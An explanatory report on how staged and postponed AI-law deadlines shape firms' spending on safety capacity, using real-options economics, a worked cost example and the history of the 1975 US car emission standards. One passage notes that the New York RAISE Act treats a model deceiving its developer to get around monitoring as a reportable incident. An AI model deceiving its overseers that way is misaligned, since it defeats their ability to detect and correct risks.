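# How phased deadlines and postponements affect firms' investment in AI safety

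## What a phased deadline is, and which AI duties have one

Laws on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) mostly take effect in stages. A legislature passes one law but gives firms until one date to stop a banned practice, until another to document their models, and often some years more to run a complete risk-management system. A phased deadline is a schedule of this kind, fixed in advance. It is meant to give firms time to prepare. Firms may also use the time to wait, and have some reason to, because legislators have postponed several AI deadlines shortly before they fell due.

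The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the EU's general law on AI, lists CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use. The law requires a firm that sells such software to employers in the EU to have a risk-management system, technical records and human oversight before it puts a new product on the market. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and gave such firms until 2 August 2026 to comply. On 19 November 2025 the Commission published a package of amendments that included a later date, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm White & Case. The old date remained the law for eight more months, though firms knew it might change. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duty would have begun, and moved the date to 2 December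 2027.

A firm that had its risk-management system ready in the summer of 2026 was sixteen months early. A competitor that had built nothing faced no penalty, but it had risked being legally barred from launching a new system in early August if the postponement had been published a week later. The question is whether a given schedule tends to make firms prepare or wait.

### Postponements, grace periods and repeals

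Firms can see a phased deadline in the law from the day it passes and plan backwards from it. A postponement changes a date already fixed in law. The 2026 regulation postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems by sixteen months for systems used in sensitive fields such as hiring, education and credit (Annex III of the Act), and by twelve months for systems that serve as safety parts of regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I). The official reason was that technical standards and national authorities were late. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the dates did not change for other duties, including the bans on certain practices, the duties on general-purpose AI models (models that can do many tasks and go into many products) and most of the transparency duties.

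In a grace period without fines, a duty takes effect on schedule but the penalty for breaching it starts later. The AI Act gives developers of general-purpose models such a period. Their duties began in August 2025, but the power to fine them began only in August 2026, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). For that year, a developer could break the law without risking a fine under the Act. Colorado's new AI law has a similar but weaker provision. Until 2030, the state's attorney general must give a firm 60 days to correct a violation before enforcing the law, unless the violation was knowing or repeated.

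EU law also uses "grace period" to mean what economists call grandfathering, which exempts products already on the market before a cut-off date. Under the amended Article 111, a firm that has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the date may keep selling that type and model with no new obligations unless it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. This rule gives firms an incentive to launch before the cut-off and then leave the design alone, which has little to do with preparing for the duty.

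A repeal removes a duty altogether, but it can look much like a postponement, as it did in Colorado. The state passed a broad AI act in 2024. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, the act was due to take effect in February 2026, and the state later postponed it to 30 June 2026. On 14 May 2026, the governor signed a replacement. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* uses the phrase "repeal and reenact, with amendments" for the same part of the statute book, but the new content is very different. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that the replacement dropped the duty of reasonable care, the annual impact assessments and the risk-management programs. Colorado therefore no longer requires the work of any firm that used the extra months to build a risk-management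 program for the state.

The EU kept most of the substance of its delayed rules. But when a deadline is postponed, a firm cannot know in advance whether the duty will survive or whether the delay is the first step of a repeal. New York's changes fall somewhere between a postponement and a repeal. Its governor signed the final version of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). That version postponed enforcement until January 2027 and also revised the scope and penalties, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

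### What a firm has to build, and how long it takes

Safety capacity means the staff, tools, tests, procedures and records a firm needs to find and reduce the risks of its products. Some of these take much longer to build than others, so the same extension can be more than enough for one duty and too short for another.

Firms can prepare required documents quickly. Illinois will require large AI developers to file a statement giving their names, addresses, main owners and contact persons, which should take days to prepare. A safety framework, the published account of how a developer assesses and handles severe risks, takes more thought, but most of the firms concerned already have one. In the findings that open the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), lawmakers noted that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" such frameworks, but found that consistency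 was lacking and that some developers reported too little.

Other duties look like paperwork but depend on slower work. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. One type of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside any test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The reporting form is short, but the 72 hours start only when the developer has determined that an incident occurred or has learned enough to reasonably believe that one did. A developer with poor monitoring may never reach that point, so reporting depends on having a monitoring system and people who can interpret its results.

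Test methods and standards take years to develop, and much of the work happens outside the firm. The AI Act relies on harmonised standards, which are European technical standards. A firm that follows them is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for these standards in May 2023. According to the European Parliament, the bodies missed the first deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, more than three years after the request, and the others are still in development. A firm can build a risk-management system without the standards, but it may have to rebuild parts of it once they appear.

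Independent auditing may take the longest to put in place. The California and New York laws rely mainly on what developers write about themselves. Illinois adds a yearly independent audit, which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) treats as part of a broader shift from transparency to verification. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of the most advanced models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. Few organisations are likely to meet all these conditions today, since many of the people with the right expertise work for the developers. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes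 the period before the audit duty begins in 2028 as time for developers to build compliance programs, but auditors need that time at least as much.

The EU has a similar shortage. Some high-risk systems need approval from an outside assessment body. Under certain conditions, the amended Act lets bodies already approved under existing product law assess AI systems for 18 months from 27 July 2026. This period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for AI in regulated products begin. To continue assessing AI systems after that, these bodies will need approval under the AI Act itself.

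### AI duties and their dates in December 2026

The California, New York and Illinois laws are aimed at the same small group of developers. All three define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a large frontier developer as one whose revenue, combined with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year. In all three, catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as one in which the model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. Colorado's law and the EU's high-risk rules cover a much wider range of firms, based on what their systems do.

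| Law and duty | What it requires | Date it binds | Earlier date, if moved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, banned practices | No social scoring, harmful manipulation and similar uses; since December 2026, no "nudification" systems | 2 February 2025; newest bans 2 December 2026 | None | European Union; European Commission |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Technical documentation; for the most capable models, assessment and reduction of systemic risks | 2 August 2025; fines for providers from 2 August 2026 | None | European Parliament |
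| EU AI Act, Annex III systems (hiring, credit, education and others) | Risk management, quality management, records, human oversight | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2026 | European Union |
| EU AI Act, Annex I systems (safety parts of regulated products) | The same duties, alongside existing product law | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2027 | European Union |
| California SB 53 | Published safety framework, a report with each new frontier model, incident reports within 15 days | 1 January 2026 | None | California Legislature |
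| New York RAISE Act | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours and a disclosure statement | 1 January 2027 | Enforcement put off in the March 2026 revision | New York State Senate; Morrison Foerster |
| Illinois SB 315, first stage | Disclosure statement; incident reports within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | None | Illinois General Assembly |
| Illinois SB 315, second stage | Published safety framework; yearly independent audit | 1 January 2028 | None | Illinois General Assembly |
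| Colorado SB 26-189 | Notice to consumers when automated tools materially influence major decisions; explanation of adverse outcomes within 30 days; human review where commercially reasonable | 1 January 2027 | Replaces an act due in February 2026, then 30 June 2026 | ArentFox Schiff; Lowenstein Sandler |

The duties already in force are mostly bans and documentation requirements. The two that would require the most new capacity, a full risk-management system in the EU and an outside audit in Illinois, are still at least a year away. Illinois allows an extra year for the safety framework, but this does little for a large developer that also operates in California and New York, because those states require nearly the same document sooner. For such a developer, the new work in Illinois is preparing for the audit.

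Colorado's law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (May 2026). The attorney general has until the same day to adopt the detailed rules. In Europe, the Commission invites firms to meet the EU AI Act's key obligations early by joining the AI Pact, a voluntary scheme.

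### Why the evidence comes from other industries

AI law is too new to provide evidence of how its deadlines affect firms. The oldest duties in the AI Act are less than two years old, the power to fine developers of general-purpose models is four months old, and the high-risk duties have not yet applied to anyone. Emissions rules, bank capital rules and chemical regulation have already been through a full cycle of deadlines, in some cases several times. American carmakers faced strict emission limits set for the 1975 model year. Banks began phasing in Basel III, an international agreement on how much capital they must hold, in 2013. EU chemical makers had registration dates in 2010, 2013 and 2018. Regulators recorded grams of pollutant per mile, capital as a share of assets, and registration files received, so researchers can see what firms did before each date and, where the date moved,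 what they did next.

These comparisons carry over only in part. One difference is how quickly AI changes, which the California Legislature gave as a reason to legislate. A filter that a power plant installs to meet a standard will still work if the standard arrives two years late, but tests written for one generation of AI models may be of little use for the next. Early spending on particular tests therefore loses value faster than early spending on a filter, which gives firms a stronger case for waiting. Delaying the duty is also worse for the public, because more new products reach the market before it binds. Staff who know how to design tests keep their value better than the tests do, so the case for waiting is weaker for hiring than for tools.

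The more serious problem is that compliance is harder to measure in AI. An inspector can test a car's exhaust against a numerical limit, but Illinois lets each developer define its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The auditor then checks, among other things, whether the developer followed its own framework. A firm could meet the deadline with a weak framework and little safety work behind it, and outsiders would struggle to tell. Evidence from industries where regulators could measure compliance therefore probably overstates what a deadline alone will achieve in AI.

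The frontier AI laws cover few firms. According to McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight*, the Illinois law is expected to apply to giants such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. With so few firms, researchers have no large sample to compare, and legislators may give considerable weight to a single developer's claim that it cannot be ready. The frontier laws therefore resemble American car regulation in the 1970s, when a handful of manufacturers dominated the market. The EU's high-risk rules apply to far more companies, many of them small, so they are closer to the rules for registering chemicals.

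## How a firm decides whether to build safety capacity now or wait

A firm that will fall under a new AI law in a year risks wasting money if it builds the required safety capacity now and the legislature then drops the rule. If it waits, it risks having to build in a hurry when the rule takes effect. Its choice depends on how much it would lose in each case and on its perceived enforcement probability, meaning how likely it thinks regulators are to enforce the rule on schedule and in its present form.

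Economists developed most of the theory for this choice by studying factories and power plants. The theory applies fairly well to safety capacity, because a firm usually can't sell a risk-management system it has paid for.

### Reasons to start early

Building safety capacity costs more when a firm starts late. A firm that leaves itself three months for a year's work has to pay for overtime and outside contractors, and it looks for specialists at the same time as every competitor that also waited. Some work can't be sped up much, however much the firm spends. People who monitor a model for dangerous behaviour learn which signals matter by watching it in use, and hiring twice as many of them doesn't halve the time this takes. If the firm doesn't have this capacity by the deadline, it may have to keep its product off the market and lose sales.

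When a project takes a long time to build, uncertainty can even be a reason to start it. The finance magazine CFO (2013) summarised an influential 1996 paper on this with the example of houses built for sale. Only builders who started years earlier profit if prices rise sharply, and a builder can often limit the loss from a fall in prices by shelving or selling the unfinished project. A firm facing an uncertain AI rule could similarly begin the slowest parts of the work and stop if the rule is dropped.

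Safety capacity also has some value even when no rule requires it, because a firm loses customers when its systems fail. That value varies with the firm's place in the market.

### Reasons to wait

Spending money later costs a firm less in today's terms because it can earn a return on the money in the meantime. If that return, the discount rate, is 10% a year, a payment of 10 next year is equivalent to 9.09 today. This favours waiting even for a firm with no doubts about the rule. Methods may also become cheaper or better. For example, a firm that waits for the European harmonised standards avoids redoing work to meet them.

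Waiting has a separate advantage, called option value, only when the firm expects to learn something. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, with no running costs. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal odds, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, the expected sales are worth $1,100 today, so a firm that builds now gains $300 on average. A firm that waits a year and builds only if the price rises gains $386 on average, in today's money. It gives up the first year's sale, but it never pays $800 for a factory whose output turns out to be worth $550. The freedom to decide later is therefore worth $86. If the odds were different but the other figures stayed the same, the firm should wait unless the chance of a price rise was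 at least 88%.

The result holds only if the firm can't recover the money and can delay investing. Pindyck noted that spending on new workers can also be partly irreversible, because hiring, training and firing are expensive. *Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) developed the approach at book length, comparing an investment opportunity to a financial option. The firm has a right to buy something later, and it uses up that right when it invests.

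Viscusi (1983) had already applied similar reasoning to regulation, showing that changes in environmental rules distort investment when firms can't reverse their decisions, and that uncertainty about the changes makes the distortion worse. For electric utilities, Teisberg (1993), in *Capital Investment Strategies under Uncertain Regulation*, found that uncertain rules on profits and losses give a rational firm reason to delay, or to choose smaller plants that take less time to build. An AI firm in doubt can also choose a smaller investment, such as hiring two people or paying an outside company to run tests, instead of building a full safety team. This gives it some protection without a large commitment, but it will tend to leave out the safety capacity that takes longest to build.

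Stokey's *Wait-and-See* (working paper 2013, journal version 2016) models a firm that knows a tax reform is coming but doesn't know the new rate. The firm's best plan always includes a period when it has money and usable projects but does not invest. This period is short if there is little uncertainty, and it doesn't begin at once if the reform is still far away. After the firm learns the rate, it carries out the stored projects in a burst. Firms preparing for the EU's high-risk duties were in roughly this position while the Commission's proposal for a later date was pending, with large uncertainty and an answer expected within months.

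Stokey's result depends on the opportunity remaining available after the wait. If rivals could take it, firms would race to invest first. No rival can take over a firm's duty to comply, so this condition holds for most of the work. But rivals can hire the specialists and book the auditors that the firm will need. Waiting is therefore riskier for the Illinois audit duty than for a document the firm's own lawyers can write.

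### A worked example

A numerical example makes it easier to compare the strength of these forces. It has the same basic form as the two-period model in Dorsey's *Waiting on the Courts* (2017), but with simpler costs. In Dorsey's model, power plants had to decide on pollution equipment before knowing whether a strict rule would apply. He pointed out that policy uncertainty usually concerns the chance that a fixed rule will take effect, rather than a price that fluctuates.

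Suppose a firm can build its safety capacity now at a cost C of €10 million. If it waits and the rule takes effect next year, it has to build in a rush at a cost of C(1 + k), which is €14 million when the rush premium k is 0.4. The discount rate r is 0.1. If the firm builds now, it also receives a private benefit b during the coming year, for example from fewer product failures. If the legislature drops the rule, the capacity keeps a value s because the firm can use some of it elsewhere. The perceived probability of enforcement is q.

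A firm that builds now pays C and gains b whatever happens to the rule. It gains s only if the rule falls, which has a probability of 1 − q. Its expected cost is therefore

C − b − (1 − q)s.

A firm that waits pays only if the rule holds, and it pays a year later. Its expected cost in today's money is

q × C(1 + k)/(1 + r).

Building now is better when the first amount is smaller than the second. Moving all terms with q to one side gives

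C − b − s < q × [C(1 + k)/(1 + r) − s].

Dividing by the bracket, which is positive here, gives the threshold above which the firm builds now:

q* = (C − b − s) / (C(1 + k)/(1 + r) − s).

| Private benefit b | Value kept if the rule falls, s | Threshold q* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.63 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.46 |

When the capacity has no use except compliance, building now makes financial sense only if the firm is at least 79% sure the rule will be enforced. Building now costs 10, while rushing next year costs 14, or 12.73 in today's money. A firm certain of enforcement would therefore save 2.73 by starting now, but a firm that waits pays nothing if the rule is not enforced. At a 60% chance of enforcement, waiting costs 7.64 on average, so a firm can have good reason to wait even if it believes the rule will probably be enforced.

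A private benefit of 2 lowers the threshold to 0.63. The firm receives it whether or not the rule is dropped, so it has the same effect as cutting the price by 2. The retained value of 4 lowers the threshold only to 0.69, because the firm receives it only if the rule is dropped. At that threshold, the chance of this is about 31%, so the 4 is worth only 1.25 on average.

With both the private benefit and the retained value, the threshold drops to 0.46, so the firm builds even if it thinks enforcement is slightly less likely than not. Together, the two benefits lower the threshold by more than the sum of their separate effects, because the private benefit makes the firm willing to build at lower odds of enforcement, where it is most likely to benefit from the retained value.

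A company that sells hiring software in both Colorado and Europe has a high s. If it built a risk-management program for Colorado's repealed act, it can probably reuse much of the work for the EU. A company that sells only in Colorado has less to reuse. Governments could raise s by refunding part of the stranded cost, but this might not speed up preparation. In Teisberg's model of utilities, which can delay projects or abandon them half-built, a larger allowance for abandoned projects does not always increase the incentive to invest.

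Only a large rush premium outweighs serious doubt about enforcement. With b and s at zero, a firm that thinks enforcement is 50% likely will build now only if rushing later would cost at least 22, compared with 10 for building now. Lost sales can create such a gap. If the firm pays 14 for rushed work and also loses 6 in profit while its product is off the market, the threshold probability of enforcement falls from 0.79 to 0.55. If the rush premium is no higher than the discount rate, the firm gains nothing from starting early, even when it is certain of enforcement. This is probably true of simple filings such as the Illinois disclosure statement.

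Technical progress, by contrast, favors waiting. If the firm expects the same capacity to cost 20% less next year, rushed work will cost 11.2 instead of 14, and the threshold rises to 0.98. AI firms may well expect savings of this size on test tools, but they are less likely to expect them on experienced staff.

The formula assumes that the firm minimises its average cost and doesn't mind risk. It also covers only one firm. In Dorsey's model, firms have different equipment costs, and those with costs below a cut-off invest early. When enforcement becomes less likely, the cut-off falls and a smaller share of firms invest early. If the rule then holds after all, more firms have to catch up. In an AI industry, growing doubts about enforcement would likewise reduce preparation gradually. The first firms to stop would be those for which safety capacity is expensive and has little other use.

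Outsiders can't observe q, although Dorsey could compare power plants that faced different degrees of legal doubt. Firms' own actions also affect q. If most of an industry is unready, the regulator may find it hard to insist on the date, as happened with American carmakers in the 1970s. Each firm therefore has to guess whether its competitors are building safety capacity.

### What a postponement costs a firm that was ready

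The example so far treats the rule as either enforced on time or dropped. Suppose instead that the legislature postpones it by a year, after the firm has spent its 10. Had the firm known, it could have spent the same 10 a year later, at a cost of 10/1.1 = 9.09 in today's money. The lost chance to defer costs it 0.91. It also has to pay staff and maintain systems for a year in which no rule requires them. Against this it can set the private benefit b for the year. The loss is therefore

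0.91 + one year's running cost − b.

A firm that builds before a postponement loses 1.91 if the running cost is 1 and there is no private benefit. With a private benefit of 2, it gains 0.09. If the postponement is sixteen months, as in the EU's Annex III duties, the loss from not deferring the investment rises to 1.19, before running costs.

The effect on competitors is larger. A firm that waited faced a rushed bill of 12.73 in today's money. After the postponement, it can build at a normal pace for 9.09, a gain of 3.64. The early firm was 2.73 ahead of it before the announcement and is now 0.91 behind, even before running costs. This reversal may discourage early work on the next deadline more than the early firm's own loss does, because every firm in the market can see that waiting was cheaper.

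A postponement still does much less harm to the incentive than a repeal, provided that firms believe the rule will survive. Suppose a firm is sure that the rule will eventually bind and fears only a one-year delay. Waiting costs it 12.73 if the date holds and 9.09 if the date moves. With b set to zero and running costs ignored, the firm should build now if q is above r/k, which is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. A running cost of 1 for the idle year raises this threshold to 0.41. Both figures are far below the 0.79 that applies when the alternative is repeal. If the firm reads the delay as the first step towards repeal, as would have been correct in Colorado, its threshold rises towards 0.79.

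Pindyck similarly concluded that, for a government trying to stimulate investment, stable and credible economic policy may matter more than tax incentives or interest rates. In recent work on European carbon pricing, Dolls, Link and colleagues found that firms that regard climate policy as credible are far more willing to invest.

### What determines the private benefit for AI firms

A high private benefit makes a firm less sensitive to how legislators set or change the deadline. Hoffmann, Trautmann and Hamprecht (2009), in *Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that companies do not necessarily postpone investment when regulation is highly uncertain. They attributed this to companies wanting to secure resources that would help them compete, use resources they already had, and relieve pressure from the institutions around them. In the example, each of these motives adds to b or to the cost of being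 late.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how much safety work companies do for profit alone. It considers one provider of a large language model and several competing firms that build it into their services. In Tsoy's example, the firms are travel agencies with AI chatbots, and an agency's reputation suffers if its chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each agency then negotiates a fee for using the language model, decides whether to add safety training of its own, and competes for customers.

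The agencies have a direct reason to invest, because they bear the cost of accidents. Accidents become rarer as the amount of safety data grows, but each additional piece of data helps less than the one before. If N is the total amount of effective safety data that an agency wants, Tsoy's result is

N = (β × P × A / λ)^(1/(1 + β)).

Here P is the accident cost that more training could remove, A measures how strongly the agency's profit depends on its costs, λ is the price of a unit of data, and β describes how quickly accidents fall as data grows. A is proportional to the size of the market. When β is 1, doubling the data halves the removable accident cost, and N grows with the square root of market size, so an agency in a market four times as large wants twice as much safety data. Large firms with visible products therefore have more private reason to build early than small firms with the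 same duties.

The provider benefits less directly, through the higher fee that agencies will pay for a safer AI model. In the main version of the economic model, it suffers no reputational loss and has no liability when an agency's chatbot fails. It never receives all of the added value, and its share depends on its bargaining power. Its safety work helps every agency at once, so its return grows with the number of customers, but it may still do less than would maximise the industry's total profit. The agencies as a group would pay for more, but each negotiates its fee separately, so the extra payment isn't made.

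Each agency also reduces its own safety work when the provider does more safety training, though the total doesn't fall. Tsoy's model doesn't include calendar time, but it seems to imply that a business customer that expects its provider to release a safer model next year has less to gain from its own safety work this year.

Each agency can win customers from the others by cutting its accident costs, so competing agencies generally invest more than would be best for the industry's joint profits. But strong competition also reduces the profits they have to protect, so total safety work may fall.

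Governments can raise the private benefit by increasing the penalties for accidents, up to a point. Tsoy found that new liability for the provider increases safety investment when training can remove most of the accident costs. When it can't, the liability mainly makes the business less profitable and may reduce investment. Moving part of the existing liability from the agencies to the provider changes only the fee, because the provider passes the cost on. In *Pollution Abatement Investment when Environmental Regulation is Uncertain*, Farzin and Kort (1998) similarly found that a higher pollution tax encourages firms to invest in cleaner production only if the tax stays below a certain rate.

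Tsoy also considered rules that set a minimum level of safety for the agencies' products. A minimum below the level they would choose anyway has no effect. A higher minimum forces them to do work that costs more than it earns, and a very strict one may lead them not to use the model at all. A deadline therefore matters only for the part of a duty that the market does not already reward. The hiring-software firm's customers may well pay for testing that prevents embarrassing errors, but they are less likely to pay for technical records that only a regulator will read. The firm therefore has most reason to put off those records until the date is certain.

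These results rest on strong assumptions. The agencies are all alike, AI doesn't allow one of them to drive the others out of business, and safety improves with data in a regular way. Regulators enforce every rule perfectly, which corresponds to q = 1 in the worked example. The model has no deadlines, and no one in it can put off an investment to a later year. The model helps identify which firms have a high b, but we need the threshold formula to connect b with timing.

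Tsoy also left out catastrophic risks, the main concern of the frontier laws. For these risks, the private benefit of safety work is probably smaller relative to the potential harm, because most of the people a catastrophe would injure are not the developer's customers, and a developer can't lose more than the company is worth. Some private benefit clearly exists, since the major developers published safety frameworks before any law required them. But the monitoring and testing needed to carry out a framework cost much more than the framework itself, and the date of the legal duty is likely to matter more for that work.

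## The 1975 car emission standards and how unprepared industries win delays

In the worked example, a firm treated the chance of enforcement as fixed. But in an industry with only a few large firms, that chance depends partly on how many of them are ready, because a regulator can stop one unready company from selling its products but can hardly stop all of them. American car makers were in this position in the 1970s, after Congress gave them until the 1975 model year to cut two pollutants by 90%.

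### How each firm's readiness affects the date

Yao (1988), in *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control*, analysed car makers' response to emission rules as a game. In a game of this kind, a car maker's research lowers its cost of complying but also helps convince the regulator that the standard is achievable. A firm that wants a weaker standard or a later deadline therefore has a reason to hold back on research.

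The regulator faces what economists call time inconsistency, which means that the best policy to announce is no longer the best one to carry out when the time comes. A strict deadline is useful while firms are still deciding whether to invest. If they reach it without having invested, enforcing it closes factories, so the regulator does better to relax it. Firms can work this out in advance, so they have less reason to believe the deadline will hold.

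In the worked example, building now costs 10, and rushing next year costs 12.73 in today's money if the rule holds. Suppose the chance of enforcement is 90% when a firm's competitors all build and 30% when they all wait. If the firm expects them to build, waiting would cost it 11.45 on average, so it builds too. If it expects them to wait, waiting would cost it only 3.82, so it also waits. The same rule can therefore produce a ready industry or an unready one, depending on what the firms expect of each other. The firms can all end up waiting without conspiring, although every one of them saves money if they all wait.

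A large firm can change the outcome by itself. Suppose its unreadiness alone would reduce the chance of enforcement from 90% to 50%, because the market can't do without its products. Waiting then costs it 6.36 on average, so it waits even if all its competitors are building. Once they realise this, they also face a 50% chance of enforcement and have the same reason to stop.

### The 90% cut and the refusal to suspend it

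Car makers had little private reason to clean up exhaust gases. Johnson (2016), in *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*, cites a 1970 paper by Phil Myers, then president of the Society of Automotive Engineers, who argued that individual buyers would not voluntarily pay extra for emission control. In the terms of the worked example, the private benefit b was close to zero. In 1969, Chrysler's director of emission control argued in a paper titled "We've done the job—What's next?" that further emission cuts would be expensive and that the health case for them was weak.

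In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest car makers, alleging that they had conspired to delay emission control devices. According to Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art*, the suit ended in a consent decree that barred them from sharing research on emission controls. As a result, nobody knew how far the technology had advanced.

The Clean Air Act amendments of 31 December 1970 required new cars of model year 1975 to emit 90% less hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) and carbon monoxide than the 1970 limits allowed, with a similar cut in nitrogen oxides due a year later. The new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set the 1975 limits at 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons and 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide per mile. *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* (Chen, Abeles and colleagues, 2004) explains that Congress deliberately set standards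 that existing technology could not meet. Carmakers faced fines of up to $10,000 for each car that broke the standards.

The Act let the EPA suspend the 1975 standards for only one year. The agency first had to find that a suspension was essential to the public interest, that the applicant had made all good-faith efforts, and that effective technology was not available. A study by the National Academy of Sciences also had to be consistent with the finding on technology.

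Five companies applied for a delay in the spring of 1972: Volvo, International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors (GM). The EPA had data on 500 test vehicles. Only one, a Chrysler, had met both limits, and nobody had yet driven it the 50,000 miles that counted as a car's useful life. The EPA's administrator, William Ruckelshaus, nevertheless refused all five applications on 12 May 1972. His staff had adjusted the test results for factors such as lead in petrol and equipment wear, and predicted that the makers could comply. They had no suitable GM test car, so they took the exhaust measurements from a GM car without a catalyst and calculated how a catalyst tested mainly on Fords would have changed them.

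George Allen, an EPA official on the hearing panel, had explained the agency's choice before the decision. If the EPA refused to suspend the standards and nobody could comply, it could still relax them later. If it suspended them and the technology then turned out to exist, it could hardly withdraw a suspension on which many people had relied. "You can correct the one; you probably can't correct the other," he said. This was sensible for an agency that wanted to keep its options open, but car makers could infer from it that the EPA would probably give way if they all failed to comply.

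### What the court feared for Ford

Four of the companies appealed, and in February 1973 a federal appeals court sent the decision back to the EPA. Writing for the court in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*, Leventhal (1973) said the EPA had the power in theory to shut down the industry but that it would "undoubtedly never be exercised", since about one American job in seven depended on car production. Senator Edmund Muskie, the law's main sponsor, had said during the debate that Congress would act if a shutdown were in sight.

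Leventhal weighed the harm of granting a suspension that the carmakers didn't need against the harm of refusing one that they did. An unneeded suspension would mean one more year of dirtier new cars. The National Academy of Sciences expected the effect on total emissions to be small, because the 1974 limits already required 80% less hydrocarbons and 69% less carbon monoxide than an uncontrolled car emitted. A wrongful refusal would hurt production and jobs, and it might also increase pollution, because drivers who couldn't get a new car they liked would keep their old ones. He concluded that a wrongful refusal was the greater risk, so the EPA had to show that its prediction was reliable. The EPA failed to do so because the prediction relied on many unexplained assumptions.

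Weighing a year of cleaner cars against a shutdown will almost always favour delay, because one year's gain is modest and a shutdown would be a disaster. The next application would therefore produce the same answer. Leventhal tried to prevent this by treating 1976 as an absolute deadline. He argued that a limited "safety valve" makes it easier to enforce the rest of a rule strictly, and he denied that his opinion supported any further suspension.

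The worked example gives this argument some support, since a short delay discourages early work much less than a repeal does. The large firm that waited when it saw a 50% chance of repeal would build if it saw a 50% chance of only a short postponement. But this is true only if firms believe the second date will hold.

Leventhal also saw a problem with Allen's plan to refuse now and relax later. Ford seemed to be ahead of GM, partly because it had worked on the most effective type of catalyst while GM had focused on another. By 1974 Ford would have tooled up for the strict limits. If any of the three big makers then failed, the EPA would probably relax the standard to what the slowest could meet. Ford would be left with cars that cost more and drove worse than its competitors' cars, because catalyst systems of the time were thought to reduce performance. Relaxing the standard late would penalize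 the firm that had done most to comply, and Leventhal could see no remedy.

International Harvester made light trucks and multipurpose vehicles that could not meet the limits while still hauling heavy loads. The EPA objected that suspending the standards for that company alone would be unfair, because it could then undersell competitors that had paid for catalysts. The court agreed and removed all manufacturers' light trucks from the 1975 car standards instead of giving one company extra time.

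### The one-year suspension and its conditions

Ruckelshaus held new hearings in March 1973 and suspended the standards on 11 April. His reasons appear in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973). The technology had improved a great deal in the eleven months since his refusal. Six GM test cars had completed 50,000 miles, after which three met the original limits and two nearly did. His staff estimated, this time with 95% confidence, the minimum share of each company's sales that could meet the limits in 1975: 93% for GM, 55% for Ford, 26% for American Motors and International Harvester, and zero for Chrysler. The industry-wide figure was 66%, which Ruckelshaus considered too little to satisfy basic demand for cars.

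These figures put GM well ahead of Ford, only two months after the court had worried about Ford's lead. Part of the change may reflect the EPA's revised method, but it also shows how little anyone outside the companies knew about their readiness. Vinsel credits the EPA's work between 1972 and 1975, including the suspension hearings, with establishing the state of the art. Carmakers had to hand over their test data to get a delay, and the EPA subpoenaed more.

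Ruckelshaus worried more about mass production than about the test results. The industry would need more than ten million catalysts, which are devices in the exhaust system that turn pollutants into less harmful gases. It had no significant experience of making or fitting them on that scale. To have a chance of meeting the 1975 deadline, carmakers had skipped their usual step of trying a new part on some models first. Ruckelshaus wrote that he might have discounted their warnings because they had an obvious interest in a delay. But a supplier of catalyst components, which could lose sales if the deadline moved, gave the same warning in the strongest terms.

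He considered requiring catalysts on all conventional cars at once, giving the industry another year to improve the catalysts while it cut emissions through engine changes, or requiring catalysts on a substantial part of production. He chose the last option and set different interim limits for California and the rest of the country.

| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
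|---|---|---|---|
| Car without controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| Federal limit for 1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| Interim limit for 1975, outside California | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| Interim limit for 1975, California | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Original limit for 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 3.1 |

Source: Senate Committee on Public Works.

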